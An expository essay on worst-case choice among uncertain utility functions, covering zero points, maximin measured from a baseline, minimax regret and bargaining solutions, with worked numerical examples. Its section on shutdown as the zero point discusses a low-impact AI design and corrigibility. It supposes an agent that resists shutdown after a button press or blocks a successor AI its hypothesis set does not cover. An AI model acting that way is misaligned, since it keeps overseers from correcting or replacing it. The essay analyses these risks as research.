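# Baselines and zero points in worst-case choice between uncertain values

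## Why the worst case depends on where each utility function is zero

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome an agent might bring about, with higher numbers for better outcomes. In standard decision theory, an agent uses one such function to decide how to act when the facts are uncertain. Sometimes the function itself is also uncertain. A person may be torn between two moral theories that rank the same acts differently, or an engineer may suspect that the objective she wrote for a machine leaves out something she cares about. Each utility function that might be correct is a *value hypothesis*, and the value hypotheses under consideration form the *hypothesis set*.

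A cautious agent can act under this kind of doubt without attaching probabilities to the hypotheses. It scores every option under every hypothesis, keeps the lowest score for each option, and chooses the option whose lowest score is highest. This rule is *maximin*. Write $u_i(\pi)$ for the expected utility of an option or policy $\pi$ under hypothesis $i$. Maximin chooses the $\pi$ that maximises

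$$\min_i \, u_i(\pi).$$

Maximin compares values from different utility functions, each of which has an arbitrary zero point. Adding a constant to one function doesn't change how that function ranks the options, but it can change which option maximin chooses. A common remedy is to measure every option relative to a shared baseline, often inaction, that has a value of zero under every hypothesis.

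### Where the hypotheses come from

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, whose robot has to reach a target quickly across dirt and grass. She writes a reward function that favours reaching the target, and dirt over grass. The robot behaves well on the terrain she has in mind, but then it meets lava, which she never thought about. Her reward function is a *proxy* for what she wants, and it matches her wishes only in the situations she considered. A reward function that penalises lava and one that ignores it would have produced the same behaviour in a training environment without lava, so her choice of proxy is not evidence for one over the other, and both belong in the hypothesis set.

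Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have their robot plan for the worst reward function in a sample from a distribution of reward functions. Averaging the hypotheses would be the simplest method, but they point out that a robot that maximises expected reward over the distribution behaves exactly as if it had one reward function, the mean, so the disagreement among the hypotheses has no further effect on its choices.

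Researchers in operations research arrive at the same rule in preference robust optimisation, where an analyst has only partial information about what a decision-maker prefers. One approach in *Multistage Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (2021) is to narrow down the possible utility functions by asking questions, such as whether the person would take a lottery or a guaranteed sum. The analyst then maximises the worst-case expected utility over the remaining functions. *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (2025) warns that the resulting decision may be too conservative, particularly when the set is large. Adding a utility function to the set can lower an option's worst score but can never raise it.

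### What preferences leave open

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences between lotteries satisfy certain axioms, some utility function represents them, meaning that the person prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. If $u$ represents the preferences, so does $au + b$, for any positive $a$ and any $b$. The factor $a$ changes the function's *scale*, the size of its unit. The constant $b$ moves its *zero point*, the outcome or policy to which the function assigns the value 0.

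Adding $b$ to the utility of every outcome does not change how lotteries compare. The probabilities in a lottery sum to one, so the expected utility of every lottery also changes by $b$. Buchak concludes in *Decision Theory* that the zero point does not count as a "real" fact about an agent's utility values.

The constants remain harmless when an agent averages over several hypotheses with fixed weights. Suppose hypothesis $i$ has weight $p_i$, and add a separate constant $c_i$ to each hypothesis. The new weighted average is

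$$\sum_i p_i\,\bigl(u_i(\pi) + c_i\bigr) \;=\; \sum_i p_i\,u_i(\pi) \;+\; \sum_i p_i\,c_i .$$

The last sum does not contain $\pi$. Every option moves by the same amount, and the best one is still the best. (Rescaling one hypothesis is different, because it works like a change in that hypothesis's weight.)

With maximin the constants do not come out so cleanly. After the same shift the agent maximises

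$$\min_i \bigl(u_i(\pi) + c_i\bigr),$$

and the hypothesis that supplies the minimum may be a different one for each option, so different options can pick up different constants. Only if every $c_i$ is the same number $c$ does the expression reduce to $\min_i u_i(\pi) + c$, which leaves the choice alone. What matters for maximin is therefore where the zeros lie relative to one another.

### Four options under two hypotheses

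An agent must choose one of four options and cannot randomise between them. Option N is to do nothing. The hypothesis set contains two utility functions, $u_1$ and $u_2$, and the last two columns show the effect of adding 40 to $u_2$.

| Option | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | Lowest score | $u_2 + 40$ | Lowest score after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N (do nothing) | 20 | 4 | 4 | 44 | 20 |
| A | 32 | 2 | 2 | 42 | **32** |
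| B | 24 | 6 | **6** | 46 | 24 |
| C | 26 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 26 |

Raw maximin picks B, with a lowest score of 6. After the shift it picks A, with a lowest score of 32, even though A is ranked last under $u_2$, below doing nothing. The shift changes only where each hypothesis has its zero. The order of the options under $u_2$ is B, C, N, A both before and after, and preferences between lotteries under $u_2$ are also unchanged.

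In the table's original numbers, every score under $u_2$ is lower than every score under $u_1$, so the minimum always comes from $u_2$ and maximin maximises $u_2$. Adding 40 to $u_2$ lifts it above $u_1$ for every option, so maximin maximises $u_1$ instead. In both cases, the lower function alone determines the choice. With smaller shifts, maximin picks B if less than 19 is added to $u_2$, C if the amount is between 19 and 24, and A if it is above 24. An agent who gave each hypothesis a weight of one half and averaged would pick A throughout, with an average score of 17 before the shift of 40 and 37 after it.

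Someone might object that the numbers could represent more than preferences, so that a score of 20 under $u_1$ is a better state of affairs than a score of 4 under $u_2$. Adding 40 to $u_2$ would then misrepresent how the two compare. This position is coherent, and economists have worked out what it requires in a parallel problem, the ranking of social outcomes by the welfare of several people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes comparisons of levels (whether one person is at least as well off as another) from comparisons of units (how large one person's gain is relative to another's). A utilitarian sum needs only comparisons of units, so its ranking stays the same when a different constant is added to each person's welfare. Maximin needs comparisons of levels because it has to identify who is worst off.

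The same requirement appears when value hypotheses take the place of people. Raw maximin makes sense if there is a fact about how a level of value under one hypothesis compares with a level under another. It is hard to see where such a fact would come from when all the evidence about each hypothesis concerns how it ranks options. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, do not assume such a fact for moral theories. Their model has no privileged zero for any theory and no privileged standard for comparing levels between theories.

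Language-model training is a more everyday example, with prompts in the role of hypotheses. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt does not change the best policy. But the paper also treats the average reward of the reference policy, the model used for comparison, as a sign of how difficult a prompt is. This requires comparing rewards across prompts, which gives no consistent answer without common anchors.

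### Measuring from a baseline

If the absolute levels carry no information, the agent can stop using them and compare differences. Pick one outcome, state or policy $b$ and call it the *baseline*. An option's *gain over the baseline* under hypothesis $i$ is $u_i(\pi) - u_i(b)$. *Anchored maximin* is maximin applied to these gains: it chooses the policy that maximises

$$\min_i \bigl[\,u_i(\pi) - u_i(b)\,\bigr].$$

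Now add any constants $c_i$ to the hypotheses. Each gain becomes

$$\bigl(u_i(\pi) + c_i\bigr) - \bigl(u_i(b) + c_i\bigr) \;=\; u_i(\pi) - u_i(b),$$

and the constants cancel one hypothesis at a time, however large they are and however much they differ. An equivalent procedure is to shift each function in advance until it assigns 0 to the baseline, and then to apply ordinary maximin. If the baseline is a *default policy*, a way of acting such as shutting down or continuing as before, and its results are uncertain, $u_i(b)$ is its expected utility and the cancellation works just the same.

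With N as the baseline, the four options give these gains:

| Option | Gain under $u_1$ | Gain under $u_2$ | Lowest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| N (do nothing) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 12 | −2 | −2 |
| B | 4 | 2 | **2** |
| C | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Anchored maximin picks B. Adding 40 to $u_2$ raises A from 2 to 42 and N from 4 to 44, so A's gain over N is still −2. The other gains over N don't change either, so the choice is still B.

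In the terms of social choice theory, subtracting the utility of doing nothing replaces a comparison of levels with a comparison of gains. This requires less comparability between the utility functions, but they still need a common unit, because the rule treats a gain of 2 under $u_2$ as larger than a gain of 1 under $u_1$. An agent could also subtract a different baseline. Minimax regret, for example, measures each option against the best one available under each hypothesis, and the constants cancel there too.

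Bargaining theory uses the same subtraction in a different rule. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat moral theories as parties to a negotiation and measure each theory's gain from a "disagreement point", which in an ordinary negotiation is the outcome if talks fail. Theories don't actually negotiate, so someone has to choose this point, and "doing nothing" is one of the candidates they list. The Nash bargaining solution then maximises the product of the gains, each raised to the power of the agent's credence in that theory. Their model also lets the agent randomise between options. Without randomising, and with equal credence in $u_1$ and $u_2$, B again wins among the four options above, with 4 × 2 = 8 against 6 × 1 = 6 for C. A is excluded because one theory loses by it.

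### Other conventions for the zero

One textbook convention fixes the zero without naming a default. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) defines the normalised utility function as the one that assigns 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. *Multistage Utility Preference Robust Optimization* similarly assigns 0 and 1 to the two ends of a range of rewards, and notes that the normalisation does not affect the preferences. That is true of each function taken singly, but the worst case over the whole set does depend on the normalisation. Under the worst-to-best convention, the four options' lowest scores become 0 for N, 0 for A, 1/3 for B and 1/2 for C, so maximin now picks C (the units have changed along with the zeros). The convention has a clearer rationale in preference robust optimisation, where every candidate function is non-decreasing in the reward,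 so the same end of the range is worst under all of them. In the example, the worst option is N under $u_1$ but A under $u_2$, so the convention assigns zero to a different option under each function.

Econometricians more often tie the zero to inaction. They estimate people's payoffs from their choices, and, as *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts, their models often set the payoff of a no-action, status-quo or outside option to zero or some other known value. John Rust's 1987 model of engine replacement is a classic case. Modellers can also use a policy instead of a single action, fixing either its immediate reward in each state or its long-run value from each state. Setting the long-run value to zero makes a default policy worth zero wherever the agent starts.

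Some methods for training language models similarly treat the answer "I don't know" as a reference action with a known reward. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) says that this makes the meaning of the rewards explicit, but that the penalties and confidence thresholds need careful calibration. The paper's own regret-based method needs no reference action, because adding a constant to the rewards does not affect it.

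In medical decisions, the utility assigned to leaving a patient untreated can determine which baseline a worst-case rule uses. *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (2022) considers rules for deciding whom to treat. The uncertainty is about how patients would fare with and without treatment, rather than which values are correct, but the same algebra applies. If leaving a patient untreated has utility zero whatever would have happened, the maximin rule minimises the worst-case loss relative to never treating anyone. If withholding a harmful treatment instead counts as a gain and withholding a helpful one as a loss, the maximin rule minimises the worst-case loss relative to treating everyone. The paper's two formulas for expected utility differ by an amount that depends on the unknown facts about the patients but is the same for every treatment rule. Similarly, the constant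 40 applied under only one hypothesis but was the same for all four options.

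## What subtracting the baseline guarantees, and what it leaves open

Under anchored maximin, no hypothesis in the set ranks the chosen policy below the baseline. The proof is short. The baseline's gain over itself is zero under every hypothesis, so its lowest gain is zero. If the agent is free to choose the baseline, then the policy it does choose, $\pi^*$, must have a lowest gain at least as high:

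$$\min_i \bigl[u_i(\pi^*) - u_i(b)\bigr] \;\ge\; \min_i \bigl[u_i(b) - u_i(b)\bigr] \;=\; 0.$$

And if the smallest gain is not negative, none of them is.

Raw maximin guarantees only that the chosen option's lowest score is at least as high as the baseline's lowest score, and the two scores can come from different hypotheses. This is why it could pick A after the shift of 40 in the four-option example, even though A is worse than doing nothing under $u_2$.

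The guarantee also covers mixtures of the hypotheses. For example, two moral theories may each be partly right, with the correct utility function being a weighted sum of theirs. If no weight is negative, the gain under the mixture is a weighted sum of gains that are all zero or more, so it can't be negative. For the same reason, the agent's policy is no worse than the baseline on average under any probabilities the agent later assigns to the hypotheses.

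The rule can be indifferent between the baseline and a unanimous improvement, meaning an option that no hypothesis ranks below the baseline and at least one ranks above it. For example, an option with gains of 0 and 5 ties with the baseline because its lowest gain is 0. A designer who wants the agent to take such options has to add a tie-break, such as comparing the second-lowest gains.

### Shutdown as the zero point

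AI safety researchers have proposed this rule as a design for a machine with little impact on the world. The designers write down a set $V$ of utility functions that they think contains the right one. They adjust each function $v$ so that immediate shutdown has an expected value of zero:

$$E\bigl[v(X)\mid O;\ \pi = \text{shutdown}\bigr] = 0 \quad \text{for every } v \in V.$$

Here $X$ is the outcome and $O$ is the set of observations that the designers program into the machine. The machine then maximises its lowest expected utility across $V$. It will choose a course of action other than shutting down only if every function in $V$ gives that course of action an expected value of at least zero. Sometimes no alternative to shutting down will meet this condition.

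In a variant, the machine also pursues a particular goal $u$, by maximising the lowest gain plus a small multiple $\varepsilon$ of the gain under $u$. Shutdown still scores zero, so the chosen policy's loss under any function in $V$ is at most $\varepsilon$ times its gain under $u$. In the four-option example, with $u_1$ as the goal, the machine picks B if $\varepsilon$ is below one half. Above one half it picks A, which gains 12 under $u_1$ but loses 2 under $u_2$.

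The variant was meant to help with *corrigibility*, the property of accepting correction and shutdown. If people are more likely to press a shutdown button when $u$ is the wrong goal, the best policy may be to behave more cautiously after a press, but that may not mean stopping. The machine could have lowered some values while pursuing $u$, and its best next step might then be to raise the lowest of them instead of shutting down.

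### Four premises

The guarantee holds if four conditions are met, each of which can fail: the correct utility function is in the hypothesis set (or is a mixture of functions in it), the agent can carry out the baseline, the agent predicts the gains correctly, and its expectations use the information its designers have.

Suppose the designers overlook a third hypothesis, under which the gains over doing nothing are 1 for A, −8 for B and 3 for C. The agent still picks B, and would do so even if B's loss under that hypothesis were 8,000. If the designers had included the hypothesis, the lowest gains would have been −2 for A, −8 for B and 1 for C, and the agent would have picked C. Alice's robot has the same problem if none of the reward functions it considers penalises lava.

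The set may include a wrong function, and people may later discover the mistake and build a successor AI without it. Anchored maximin guarantees that the first agent won't block the successor only if the function the successor would serve is also in the first agent's set. The shutdown baseline includes whatever people would have gone on to build, so blocking the successor would lower expected value, relative to shutdown, under that function.

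Ruling out a loss also requires the baseline to be available. A surgeon can compare every option with never having operated, but she can no longer choose that once the operation has begun. The constants still cancel when the baseline is unavailable, so the comparison remains well defined, but the highest minimum gain may be negative. If the only options are A and another with gains of −5 and 3, the agent picks A and accepts a loss under $u_2$.

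Every gain is the difference between two forecasts, so an error in only one of them makes the gain wrong by the same amount. Suppose the agent expects doing nothing to be worth −6 under $u_2$, when it is really worth 4. The other options' gains under $u_2$ then look 10 points larger than they are. The lowest gains appear to be 8 for A, 4 for B and 6 for C, so the agent picks A, which is worse than doing nothing under $u_2$. If no estimated gain is wrong by more than some amount, the agent's choice is worse than doing nothing by at most that amount under any hypothesis. For a shutdown baseline, though, the errors could be large, because the agent has to forecast what people will do after it shuts down, including whether they will build a safe AI of their own. Some of that forecast depends on calculations too hard for the agent to complete, and it is unclear how much of the guarantee still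 holds in that case.

The premise about information matters when the designers know more than the agent. Suppose the agent thinks two states of the world are equally likely. In one state, a policy gains 10 under $u_1$ and loses 6 under $u_2$. In the other state, the figures are reversed. The policy's expected gain is 2 under both hypotheses, so the agent prefers it to doing nothing. But the designers may know which state they are in. If they do, the policy's expected result given what they know is a loss of 6 under one of the hypotheses. The agent accepted that loss because the policy would gain 10 under the same hypothesis in the other state, which isn't the actual one.

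The designers cannot fix this by giving the agent everything they know, because nobody can write down everything they remember. Even with a full record, an agent that reasons badly may make the same mistakes as one with a partial record.

Full information can also interfere with learning about values. Suppose one option has a gain of 5 under $u_1$ and 0 under $u_2$, another has the reverse, and a compromise gains 3 under both. Without further evidence, anchored maximin picks the compromise. Now suppose the agent first sees a signal that points to the correct utility function 75% of the time. Following the signal has an expected gain of 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 whichever function is correct, so the agent prefers to follow it, and it learns about values without assigning probabilities to the hypotheses. But if the agent's initial information already contains everything the signal could reveal about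 values, the signal is equally likely to point either way under both hypotheses. Following it then has an expected gain of at most 2.5 under one of them, so the agent picks the compromise. There is no obvious way to keep both the learning and the full guarantee.

### Non-deteriorating choice

Economists usually define rational choice as choosing an option at least as good as every other one available. *Non-deteriorating Choice Without Full Transitivity* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2007) studies a weaker requirement, that the chosen option be at least as good as a single reference alternative. The reference must be feasible, and it might be the status quo or the goods a consumer already owns. Game theorists call this requirement individual rationality.

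For groups, Bossert and Suzumura require a choice to be at least as good as the reference for every member, and to be efficient, meaning that no other feasible option is strictly preferred by every member. Anchored maximin satisfies both conditions when value hypotheses replace members. It meets the first because of its guarantee. It meets the second because an option that was strictly better under every hypothesis would have a higher lowest gain, so the rule would have chosen that option instead.

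In the four-option example, the reference is doing nothing. A fails because it is worse than the reference under $u_2$. Doing nothing fails on efficiency because B and C are both better under each hypothesis. B and C both pass, but C is better under $u_1$ and B is better under $u_2$. These conditions use only the order in which each hypothesis ranks the options, so they cannot determine whether to choose B or C.

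Efficiency does little to narrow the options without a reference point. Bossert and Suzumura point out that if one member's ranking is the exact reverse of everyone else's, every option is efficient.

Their framework also allows the reference to change over time, for example to the agent's last choice. An agent could then move from $y$ to $x$, from $x$ to $z$, and from $z$ back to $y$. A transitive preference without ties cannot produce this cycle. Anchored maximin with a fixed hypothesis set cannot produce it either, unless all three options tie under every hypothesis, because no step may lower value under any hypothesis. For the same reason, an agent that keeps adopting its last choice as the new baseline never falls below the original one under any hypothesis.

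### What scale decides

Anchored maximin chooses between B and C by comparing the sizes of gains under different hypotheses. But preferences between lotteries fix neither the zero nor the scale of each utility function, and subtracting the baseline leaves the scale arbitrary.

The baseline determines which options are acceptable, but scale affects the choice among them. Multiplying every value of $u_2$ by 10 changes the gains under $u_2$ to −20 for A, 20 for B and 10 for C, and the lowest gains across both hypotheses to −20, 4 and 6. The choice then moves from B to C, as it would with any factor above 4. No positive factor makes A acceptable, because multiplying a loss by a positive number leaves it a loss.

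Scale also affects how an agent divides its effort. Suppose it has ten hours to spend, and each hour can produce a gain of 4 under one hypothesis or a gain of 1 under the other. The agent maximizes the lowest gain by making the two gains equal, so it spends two hours on the first hypothesis and eight on the second, for a gain of 8 under each. Most of the effort goes to the function that is harder to raise. If a change of unit makes an hour worth 10 under the second hypothesis, the agent spends about seven hours on the first and three on the second. A designer could reduce this effect with a formula that gives most weight to the lowest gain but some to the others, though this would allow some losses.

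Bargaining theorists have studied equal division of this kind for decades. A bargaining problem consists of the combinations of utilities the parties can reach together and a disagreement point. The *egalitarian solution* is the highest point at which all parties gain equally over the disagreement point. When the parties can trade gains smoothly, this point also maximizes the smallest gain. If the parties are value hypotheses and the disagreement point is the baseline, the result is anchored maximin.

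In the four-option example, doing nothing is the only option with equal gains under both hypotheses, but a lottery over the options can also have equal expected gains. With $u_2$ multiplied by 10, a lottery with a one-third chance of A and a two-thirds chance of B has an expected gain of 6⅔ under both hypotheses, as does one with a one-ninth chance of A and an eight-ninths chance of C. This is more than C's lowest gain of 6, so an agent that could randomise would choose a lottery of this kind. Every lottery that reaches 6⅔ includes at least a one-in-nine chance of A. The guarantee covers only the lottery's expected value, so the lottery can still select an action that is worse than doing nothing under $u_2$.

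Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, characterised the egalitarian solution and generalised it to solutions in which the parties' gains are in fixed proportions. Multiplying $u_2$ by 10 and then equalising gains has the same effect as requiring the original gain under $u_1$ to be ten times the original gain under $u_2$. Choosing the scales therefore sets an exchange rate between the hypotheses.

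Bargaining theorists disagree about whether such an exchange rate means anything. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Rachmilevitch (2012) writes that the egalitarian solution presupposes that utilities have a concrete meaning, such as willingness to pay, while the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions treat them as numbers with no meaning beyond representing preferences. In another paper, Rachmilevitch notes that the egalitarian solution is not independent of equivalent utility representations, so replacing a party's utility function with an equivalent one can change the result even though the party's preferences stay the same.

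Either of the other two solutions would remove the dependence on scale. The Nash solution, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply to moral theories, ranks options by the product of the gains. Multiplying $u_2$ by 10 makes every product ten times as large, so B stays ahead. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution uses each party's gain as a share of the most that party could gain without leaving anyone worse off than at the disagreement point. In the example, these maximum gains are 6 under $u_1$ and 2 under $u_2$. B's lowest share is two thirds and C's is one half, whatever the units. But the shares depend on which options are available, so a new option could change the comparison between B and C even if the agent never chose it.

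### Minimax regret

*Minimax regret* also removes the constants, but it does not guarantee that the choice is at least as good as doing nothing. An option's regret under a hypothesis is its shortfall from the best option under that hypothesis, and the rule chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_i \ \Bigl[\max_{\pi'} u_i(\pi') - u_i(\pi)\Bigr].$$

In the four-option example, the best option is A under $u_1$, with a score of 32, and B under $u_2$, with a score of 6.

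| Option | Regret under $u_1$ | Regret under $u_2$ | Largest regret | Largest regret with $u_2 \times 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N (do nothing) | 12 | 2 | 12 | 20 |
| A | 0 | 4 | **4** | 40 |
| B | 8 | 0 | 8 | **8** |
| C | 6 | 1 | 6 | 10 |

With the original numbers, minimax regret picks A, even though A is worse than doing nothing under $u_2$. The proof for anchored maximin does not apply here because it requires one available option whose gain is zero under every hypothesis. Minimax regret measures from the best option under each hypothesis, which is A under one and B under the other, so no option has a gain of zero under both.

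One can still argue for A, because choosing B gives up 8 under $u_1$ to gain 4 under $u_2$, which is a poor trade if the units are comparable. Missed gains count against an option under minimax regret, whereas anchored maximin depends only on the option's lowest gain over the baseline.

The case for A depends heavily on the units. Minimax regret picks B if $u_2$ is multiplied by 10, and C if the factor is between 1.5 and 8. Scale can therefore determine whether minimax regret picks something worse than doing nothing, but it can never determine this for anchored maximin.

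Minimax regret also depends on options the agent won't take. If we add an option E, worth 0 under $u_1$ and 20 under $u_2$, neither rule chooses it, but the best score under $u_2$ rises from 6 to 20. The largest regrets become 18 for A, 14 for B and 15 for C, so minimax regret switches from A to B. Anchored maximin picks B with or without E, because adding E doesn't change any other option's gain over doing nothing.

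## Why the rule so often chooses the baseline

Doing nothing has a gain of zero however many hypotheses the designers add. Any other option needs a positive gain under all of them to beat it, and each added hypothesis can make this harder but never easier. Suppose an option has a 90% chance of beating the baseline under any one hypothesis, independently of the others. Its chance of beating the baseline under every hypothesis is 35% with ten hypotheses and 0.5% with fifty. Real hypotheses tend to agree more than independent ones would, so the chance falls more slowly.

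Even a tiny loss under one hypothesis can make the rule choose the baseline. If the designers in the four-option example add a hypothesis under which doing nothing is better than A, B and C by 0.01, the lowest gains of B and C fall to −0.01, and the agent does nothing. It gives up B's gains of 4 and 2 under the other hypotheses to avoid a loss of 0.01 under the new one.

If a set contains both a function $v$ and its opposite $-v$, no option can beat the baseline, whatever other hypotheses the set contains. An option that gains $g$ under $v$ gains $-g$ under $-v$, and the lower of the two is $-|g|$, which is never above zero. An option can at best tie with the baseline, and only if $v$ is indifferent between them. A designer might well include such a pair if, for example, she didn't know whether a larger population was better or worse. The result holds even if the two functions use different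 units, because scale doesn't affect the sign of a gain.

### When nothing beats the baseline

Opposite hypotheses are one case of a general condition. Suppose that there are finitely many hypotheses and that the agent can randomise among finitely many options, including the baseline. Let $g_i(\pi)$ be the gain of policy $\pi$ over the baseline under hypothesis $i$. Then no policy has a positive lowest gain, $\min_i g_i(\pi)$, if and only if the hypotheses can be given non-negative weights $p_i$, summing to one, under which no policy has a higher weighted average utility than the baseline.

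One direction needs only arithmetic. If the baseline is optimal for some weights, then every policy has

$$\sum_i p_i\, g_i(\pi) \le 0.$$

If all of a policy's gains were positive, this average would be positive too. It isn't, so the lowest gain is zero or negative.

The other direction uses von Neumann's minimax theorem. A policy's lowest gain equals its lowest weighted average gain over all possible weightings, because putting all the weight on the worst hypothesis gives the minimum. The theorem allows the maximum and the minimum to change places:

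$$\max_\pi \min_p \sum_i p_i\, g_i(\pi) \;=\; \min_p \max_\pi \sum_i p_i\, g_i(\pi).$$

If no policy has a positive lowest gain, the left side is zero, because the baseline's lowest gain is zero. The right side is then also zero, so for some weights no policy has an average gain above zero. The baseline is optimal for those weights, because its average gain is zero whatever the weights.

Anchored maximin keeps to the baseline if any set of weights on the hypotheses would make the baseline optimal, whereas an agent that maximises expected utility considers only its own weights. With $v$ and $-v$, equal weights cancel the two functions and make every policy optimal, including the baseline. The rule also keeps to the baseline if it is the best option under any one hypothesis, because that hypothesis can be given all the weight.

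Here is a case with two hypotheses where the condition holds.

| Option | Gain under $u_1$ | Gain under $u_2$ | Average with weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P | 4 | −2 | −0.2 |
| Q | −3 | 1 | −0.2 |

With a weight of 0.3 on $u_1$, the baseline has a higher average value than both P and Q, so no lottery over the options can do better than the baseline under every hypothesis. An agent that gave the hypotheses equal weight would choose P, which has an average gain of 1.

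If Q's gain under $u_2$ rises from 1 to 3, the baseline is at least as good as P only if the weight on $u_1$ is at most one third, and at least as good as Q only if that weight is at least one half. No weighting satisfies both conditions, so some policy must beat the baseline. One such policy is to choose between P and Q by tossing a fair coin, which gives an expected gain of 0.5 under each hypothesis. But P and Q each still have a negative gain under one hypothesis, so an agent that can't randomise stays at the baseline.

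### The argument for caution

Caution makes the most sense when mistakes are permanent. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the example of a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because its designers misspecified its reward function. The designers can correct the function immediately, but the equipment stays broken. If the robot had waited, they could have corrected the function first and then put the robot to work. When the people in charge don't know the right values but expect to learn more about them, it is often easier to make up for a missed opportunity than a destroyed one.

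*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) makes a related argument about agents that are uncertain how the world works. With high probability, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will not choose to cause an event that has never happened before, if the event belongs to a specified complexity class. The agent can still do better than the mentor it learns from. For example, if heads earns a reward of 1 and tails earns 1/2, a mentor who flips a fair coin gets tails half the time, while the agent can see that heads earns more and choose it.

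Unlike that agent, which avoids novelty, anchored maximin avoids actions whose ranking against the baseline is disputed among the hypotheses. It rejects even a familiar, well-understood action if one hypothesis ranks that action slightly below the baseline. Many of the actions it rules out would be easy to undo, so the argument from irreversible harm doesn't obviously support rejecting them.

### What caution costs

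Sometimes inaction is the irreversible choice. In *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, Manski (2009) imagines a disease called x-pox that infects everyone and kills anyone left untreated. One of two treatments works, but nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal.

Suppose a doctor has one patient, who will die without treatment. The doctor doesn't know which drug is effective and won't pick one at random. This uncertainty is about facts, but the rule works the same way as it does for values. Compared with no treatment, each drug saves one life if it is effective and none if it isn't. Each drug's lowest gain is therefore zero, so anchored maximin is indifferent between treating the patient and letting the patient die. If the ineffective drug also has unpleasant side effects, the rule prefers no treatment. This happens because subtracting the baseline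 sets the value of the patient's death to zero, so the harm of inaction isn't counted as a loss.

A health agency with many patients can give each drug to half of them, and half will survive whichever drug works. This policy has a positive gain in both cases, so anchored maximin prefers it to doing nothing.

Regulators face a version of the doctor's problem when they can't assign probabilities to the effects of a new technology. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) starts from three conditions that the philosopher John Rawls set for using maximin. The chooser must have no reliable probabilities, care very little about gains above the minimum that maximin secures, and find the worst outcomes of the alternatives hardly acceptable. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner used these conditions to defend a precautionary principle, adding the requirement that the threats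 be realistic.

Sunstein thinks the condition about gains rarely holds in disputed policy. He argues that eliminating the worst cases for artificial intelligence would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He thinks maximin makes most sense when the worst case under one option is much worse than under the other, the possible gains are not hugely different, and following the rule doesn't cause very large losses. In his example, permitting a technology could produce anything from a net benefit of $2 billion a year to a net loss of $10 million, compared with banning it. Maximin favours the ban, but Sunstein would consider permitting the technology if the loss of $10 million is "not a big deal".

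If the baseline is a ban, permitting the technology could lose $10 million, so anchored maximin bans it. If the baseline is permission, a ban could lose $2 billion or gain $10 million, so the rule permits the technology, again choosing the baseline.

Some precautions pass the test even with inaction as the baseline. Sunstein describes a regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion. Its net benefit is at least $50 million, so regulators can adopt it without knowing the probabilities.

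Economists have long objected that maximin requires infinite risk aversion. Sunstein rejects this because the objection presupposes probabilities, and maximin is meant for cases without them. He concedes that the objection has some force when people know the probability of disaster lies in a low range, such as between 0.02% and 0.05%. This concession also matters for value hypotheses. One designer may think that $-v$ has some unknown chance of being right while another is nearly certain that it's wrong, but anchored maximin treats them alike if both include $-v$ in the set.

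In an earlier essay, *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein lists four situations in which the rule is attractive for regulation. Three depend on probabilities: the worst cases are very bad and fairly likely, or unlikely but bad enough to dominate the expected value, or more likely than usual because the distribution has a fat tail. Conventional cost–benefit analysis could also support eliminating the worst case in these situations. Maximin has a distinct role only in the fourth, where regulators can't assign probabilities. Sunstein adds that a technology may offer "miracles", extraordinarily high payoffs of low or unknown probability, which maximin does not take into account.

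### An untested treatment

Manski's work on treatment choice shows how far anchored maximin can differ from minimax regret. In his 2009 paper, a school district knows that pupils complete an average of 2.7 grades of high school in four years under its current curriculum. It could add a summer preparatory programme, under which the average might be anything from 0 to 4. The programme would therefore change the average by between −2.7 and 1.3 grades.

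If the district enrols a fraction $\delta$ of pupils, the lowest gain is $-2.7\delta$. Anchored maximin therefore sets $\delta$ to zero. Under minimax regret, the district compares two possible mistakes. If the programme turns out to be worth 0, it loses $2.7\delta$ by having enrolled some pupils. If the programme is worth 4, it loses $1.3(1-\delta)$ by having left others out. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

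$$\delta = \frac{1.3}{1.3 + 2.7} = 0.325.$$

The largest regret is then about 0.88 grades, compared with 1.3 if nobody enrols and 2.7 if everyone does. The district could also end up about 0.88 grades below the baseline, a risk that anchored maximin would not allow.

Manski sees no intrinsic reason for a planner to treat adopting a bad innovation as a worse mistake than rejecting a good one. In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (2025), he defends minimax regret because a choice with small maximum regret is close to optimal in every possible state of the world. However, although dividing a population between treatments gives everyone the same chance of each treatment beforehand, similar people end up with different treatments, which many find unfair. Division is also impossible for a clinician with one patient.

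More data doesn't necessarily help a maximin planner. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, study a policymaker who has noisy evidence about a new policy, such as estimates of its effects in other countries. They prove that keeping the status quo regardless of the data is maximin optimal under two assumptions. The status quo must be at least as good as the new policy in at least one possible state, and its worst outcome across such states must be as bad as its worst outcome overall. No decision rule can do better than the status quo in those states, so none can have a better worst case.

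If gains are measured from the status quo, their second assumption always holds, because the status quo's gain is zero in every state. Anchored maximin chooses the status quo if it is the best option in even one state.

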